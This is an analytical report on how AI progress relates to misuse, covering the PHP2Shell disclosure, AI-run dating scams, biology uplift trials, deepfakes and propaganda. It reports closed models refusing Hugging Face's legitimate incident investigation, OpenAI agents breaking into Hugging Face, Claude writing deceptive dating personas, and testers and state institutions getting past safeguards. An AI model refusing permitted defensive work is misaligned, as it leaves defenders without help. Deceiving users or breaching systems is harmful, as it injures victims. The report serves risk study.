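PHP's developers had given the fix in advance to large web hosts and software distributors so that many sites could update as soon as the flaws became public. The plan failed at the last moment. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration, which kept circulating after the company deleted it. Chainguard, Dan Lorenc's company, then shipped software containing the fix before the agreed time. This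 made its customers safer but let attackers study a fix that most PHP users could not yet install.

Lorenc said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's record from October 17 partly supports Lorenc, because it suggests somebody outside the trusted group already knew about the flaws. But Amazon could not say whether the attempts it saw would have worked on real systems.

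Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access, and Japanese banks also went offline. Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

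Defenders can sometimes block an attack before a patch is available. CrowdSec, which sells filters for this purpose, reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that its filter for the attack was running almost four hours before PHP released its patches. The filter stopped requests from 17 addresses before the flaws were in the CVE catalogue.

### Why was there so little damage?

By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that there was still no mass exploitation four days later. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy servers he had set up to favour the attacker. Unit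 42 had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

At least one group seems to have succeeded on real servers by then. In November, Dream Research described what appeared to be a Chinese AI-assisted campaign that had combined the PHP flaws with an operating system flaw to take full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. Dream Research had found traces of the campaign on October 25, so the public reports published the next day were already out of date. Twenty-five servers is still very few, given that PHP runs most of the world's websites.

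Quick patching can explain only part of this. Greig cites a count that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running versions too old to receive official fixes. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. If patching had been the main protection, attackers could have taken over unpatched machines in large numbers, but nobody had reported such a wave of takeovers by the end of October.

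The flaws were probably just hard to exploit. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits the coordinated release with preventing some break-ins, but also thinks "we got lucky". The flaws may not stay hard to exploit. The security company Trail of Bits says it has a private exploit that works on ordinary servers under load. On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack path, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

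The case is therefore good evidence that AI can help defenders find a serious flaw before criminals use it widely, but weak evidence that defenders would act in time if the flaw were easy to exploit. It also can't show what would have happened without AI. The flaw might have stayed unused for years, or an attacker might have found it first.

### How Hugging Face analysed the July break-in

Language models that sort through Hugging Face's security alerts helped it notice the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. The company also used AI to reconstruct what the agents had done, but the closed models it tried first refused. The work meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

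Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, took the case as proof that American models should have fewer restrictions. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote, according to Fortune (2026). But Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The agents that attacked it were also running with reduced safeguards for a test, so the case can't show what would happen if safeguards were reduced for everyone.

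The problem was that the safeguards gave a known company no more access than an unknown user. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, and doing so before July might have prevented the delay. Few other victims could have managed as well without that access. Hugging Face has AI specialists and its own computers for running large models, whereas a small shop would have needed outside help.

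### Giving defenders a head start

Trusted-user programmes are one form of differential access, a broader proposal for developers to give defenders better or earlier access to AI than attackers get. Developers would offer weaker hacking abilities to everyone, stronger ones to vetted users and the most dangerous ones to a few organisations. Project Glasswing is the best-known example.

A head start helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before it ends. Glasswing's partners had 16 days before OpenAI released a similar model, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. PHP's developers needed 71 days to release a fix for one urgent problem, and most owners still had to install it after that.

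Developers can protect the most people by choosing defenders whose work covers many others. A shop that rents space from a large web host may get a PHP fix without doing anything, while one that runs its own server has to notice the problem and repair it. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, quotes a security consultant who expected small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most for this reason. A model that finds flaws would help such a business little if nobody there can act on the results. A vetted security company could use the model for it, but somebody would still have to pay for the work.

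Adding organisations to the trusted group also makes leaks more likely. If each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, a group of 10 has an 18% chance of a leak and a group of 50 has a 64% chance. This is a problem for small organisations, because including them makes the group large.

Many volunteer projects maintain software that large companies depend on, but have little money or time. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. IAPS notes that outsiders can't tell how much of Glasswing's far larger computing credit reaches open-source maintainers. It adds that Glasswing appeared to leave out the main makers of industrial control equipment, whose customers are among the slowest to patch.

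Even projects with access to AI tools can struggle to keep up with reports of flaws. The PHP Foundation had scanned its code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year and used an OpenAI tool to check reports. Between July and mid-October, its security team published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 other reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Maintainers of the open-source projects that Anthropic had alerted by November had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

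IAPS therefore recommends paying maintainers to fix flaws as well as researchers to find them, and cites a German programme that does both. PHP's experience supports this. The PHP Foundation says that several people could not have worked full time on the October fix without its funding.

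## Does the link hold for fraud, biological weapons and other misuse?

The link is weaker outside hacking, because something other than coding or reasoning ability usually limits the wrongdoer. A fraudster needs victims' trust, and a propagandist needs an audience. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge. Better models remove some of these limits but barely affect others.

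The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers all of these fields. Bengio and colleagues found many well-documented cases of fraud and fake intimate images made with AI, but had little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Most of the evidence therefore comes from single cases and experiments rather than data on trends.

### What a dating scam still needs people for

A traditional dating scam needs many people who can write to victims for weeks in the victims' own language. Language models have removed much of that need. In April 2026, an app studio in China was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Writing that many by hand in two weeks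 would have taken about 350 people, each typing a message a minute for eight hours every day.

The studio still recruited real people, who made up about a quarter of the profiles users saw. These workers helped convince users that the apps were genuine by making live video calls and following users on social media, which Claude could not do. If the AI personas led 1,000 people a day to ask for a video call and the workers could make only 200, a model that chatted twice as well would bring in more requests but no more calls. Convincing deepfakes, which are fake images, sound or video of real people, could remove this limit, but they would come from progress in video models rather than in reasoning. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the report, says that fraudsters increasingly use deepfakes.

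Finding victims is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a dating scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and OpenAI thinks this targeting was a key reason men responded. A chatbot greeted them, and human operators using ChatGPT then took over. Another group posed as law firms that could recover money lost in earlier scams. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to make fake membership cards for its supposed lawyers, so AI also helped the group seem trustworthy.

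These cases are much better evidence that AI lets fraudsters talk to more people than that it increases losses. The scammers' own messages suggest that the Indonesian scam brought in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and nobody knows what the scammers would have earned without AI. A trial could send AI-written and human-written messages to people chosen at random and count the replies, but that would not measure losses. The FBI's figures for AI-related complaints and Verizon's for phishing don't settle whether AI increases losses either.

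Fraud probably also gains less than hacking from each new model. Anthropic saw no new technique in the dating-app case, and a small model was good enough to suggest replies for the paid workers. Once a model can chat convincingly, better reasoning adds little there. It can still help with other parts of the business, such as building the apps, which the studio also used Claude for.

### Biology on a screen

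For biological and chemical weapons, models have made the most progress on knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with doctorates on open-ended science questions. Models passed the experts in biology first, and their performance in chemistry was catching up. The largest controlled studies of people using AI are about biology, so the evidence on chemical weapons is thinner.

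In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, as the agent did in Yu and colleagues' hacking experiment.

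AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a laboratory procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is less than 4.7 times the chance. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, for example, 54% would succeed with it.

### Novices in a laboratory

The effect was much smaller when novices had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that resembled parts of dual-use biological work.

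| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |

If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better, so the main result can't show whether AI helped. Other results suggest that it helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the top of its range is just below the bottom of the range in the study of on-screen problems. The two studies measured different things, but this is fairly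 good evidence that AI from 2025 helped novices more with on-screen problems than with laboratory work.

Smaller trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists a pilot of this kind with ten participants. The AI group did better, but there were too few participants to make the result reliable. The paper also lists an Anthropic trial with eight participants, in which AI made no visible difference.

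AISI is more confident that AI helps. It says that novices in its internal studies could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the only task that enough people completed to check for it. AISI gave no success rates, so Hong and colleagues' trial is the stronger evidence for now.

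### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A common explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, which fits this account. If this explanation is right, models could keep improving for years without helping novices much.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is weaker than it sounds. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. They distinguish basic manual skills, which people can learn in days or weeks and many students and amateurs already have, from expert judgement, which takes years. Their argument draws on working scientists' experience rather than an experiment, but it fits one result of the trial, in which more than half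 of the people without AI mastered a task that the researchers had expected to be hard.

A second look at the trial's records suggests that the models were also at fault. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied a planning step that people could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got it right, and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded by hand. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had worked from a correct plan. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate by hand was 41%. This is an upper bound, because some of the others might have failed even with a correct plan.

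The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so the trial's small effect is weak evidence about current models. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much the better advice helps. Including people with some training would also be useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. CrowdStrike makes the same argument about mid-level hackers.

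Even if such a trial found a large effect, advice from a model would not by itself overcome other obstacles. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

### Who uses AI for dual-use biology?

State institutions matter as well as novices. In its September report, Anthropic described a search of 30 days of Claude activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial. The search found about 35 research projects. Most were normal civilian work, but a few could also have helped someone develop weapons. Anthropic took its cases as evidence that such institutions evade its access controls, not that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. A state laboratory already has more of what a model can't provide, such as trained staff and equipment, than a novice does.

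Developers put stronger safeguards on biology than on most other subjects. According to AAP, several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one model, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. These safeguards therefore delay misuse but can't be relied on to prevent it.

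Safeguards work less well when the same research could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let some of the state-linked work through. Anthropic concluded that it needs to check who its users are, as it does for hacking.

### Sexual deepfakes

Making a sexual deepfake requires a picture of the victim and a model that can alter images. Ready-made apps do the work, so neither planning nor programming is a serious obstacle. One study cited by AAP found that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in simulating the undressing of women. This shows whom the apps are made to target, but not how many users or victims there are.

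Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's finding that deepfakes are becoming more realistic and harder to identify. Better image models are probably the cause. A model that reasons better about software doesn't necessarily produce more convincing pictures. The dating-app studio, for example, had access to Claude but used a separate image-editing model for its personas' photographs.

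This argument is based on how the tools work, not on measurements. Researchers could test it by taking models released at about the same time and comparing their scores for realistic images with their general scores. The separation may weaken as developers build models that handle text, images and sound together. If the same training improved all three, general progress would improve deepfakes more directly.

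### Propaganda without an audience

AI has made political text extremely cheap to produce, but most of it seems to reach very few people. Anthropic removed an account linked to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers, though the operation might have found an audience if Anthropic hadn't stopped it early.

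The operations with the widest reach already had an audience. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude write material for a radio station, which broadcast it every day. OpenAI saw a similar pattern on social media, where some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none. It thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

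In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort appeared to employ at least hundreds of people and run thousands of fake accounts, and an organisation with those resources can manage without any particular model.

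Persuasion is more closely linked to general ability. When people discussed political issues with a model in AISI's experiments, larger models changed their views more. AISI gave a set of open models the same further training, so differences in that training can't explain the result. But training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and small models trained this way could rival much larger ones. So a propagandist might gain more from specialised training than from waiting for the next general model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

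Ordinary use of chatbots has not had an obvious effect of this kind. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research the 2024 election in the week before it. In a separate experiment, chatbots and internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. This result is reassuring about people who look for information themselves, but the experiment didn't test chatbots set up to mislead them, and AISI notes that other studies have had less reassuring results. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale by early 2026.

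### Four points of comparison

How directly better AI leads to more misuse depends partly on how much of the work is digital, what physical work remains, how soon the wrongdoer learns whether an attempt worked, and how many attempts are possible.

| Field | Digital share of the work | Time to check success | Attempts possible | Physical steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Nearly all | Often seconds or minutes | Thousands | Usually none |
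| Fraud | Most | Days or weeks, until the victim pays | Thousands of people at once | Few, such as collecting cash |
| Sexual deepfakes | Nearly all | Seconds, by looking | Almost unlimited | None |
| Influence campaigns | Most | Hours for views, much longer for changed opinions | Many posts, but few large audiences | Few, such as running a radio station |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge and planning | Often days or weeks | Few | Getting materials and doing laboratory work |

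Quick checks and quick attempts make each other more useful. Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds 1% of the time. If each attempt takes ten minutes, an agent can make about 1,000 in a week and will almost certainly succeed at least once. If each takes a week, the chance of at least one success in a year is only 41%.

Sexual deepfakes match hacking on all four points, but they depend mainly on image models. The four points show how easily an AI's ability turns into misuse, but not which ability the task needs. Hacking follows general ability most directly because all four points favour it and it needs the programming and reasoning skills that developers most want to improve. Many hacking problems also have answers that a machine can check, and developers can train models on such problems.

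### Where this account is weak

The contrast between hacking and biology is weaker for biology tasks done on a computer, which also seem to improve with general AI ability. Anthropic found that training models on a stronger model's answers could help them gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the answers contained little about either subject. This is unusually direct evidence that general reasoning carries over to both fields, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from training on its models' answers.

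Biologists also use specialised AI tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the high-performing ones have potential for misuse. These tools can improve without progress in general models, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that general agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own. Better coding agents may therefore let more people use specialised tools they couldn't have operated themselves. GovAI also expects that laboratory work may become easier to automate, which would weaken the main physical limit in the table.

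Hacking also has slower and less digital stages. A hacker may need to deceive an employee, avoid the security staff or turn stolen data into money, and a machine can't quickly check whether any of these will work. The link to general ability is strongest for finding and exploiting flaws in software, and weaker for cybercrime as a business.

The contrast may also come partly from how much data researchers can collect. They can run hundreds of hacking tests overnight, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks and still had too few successes for a clear answer. A link between general ability and fraud or laboratory skill could exist without anyone having enough data to detect it.

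A weaker link also doesn't mean less expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak with a hypothetical result in which a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Suppose such an outbreak has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, and doubling the chance adds another $5 billion. Even at the doubled chance, 99 years in 100 would pass without an outbreak, so yearly totals would almost never show the increase.
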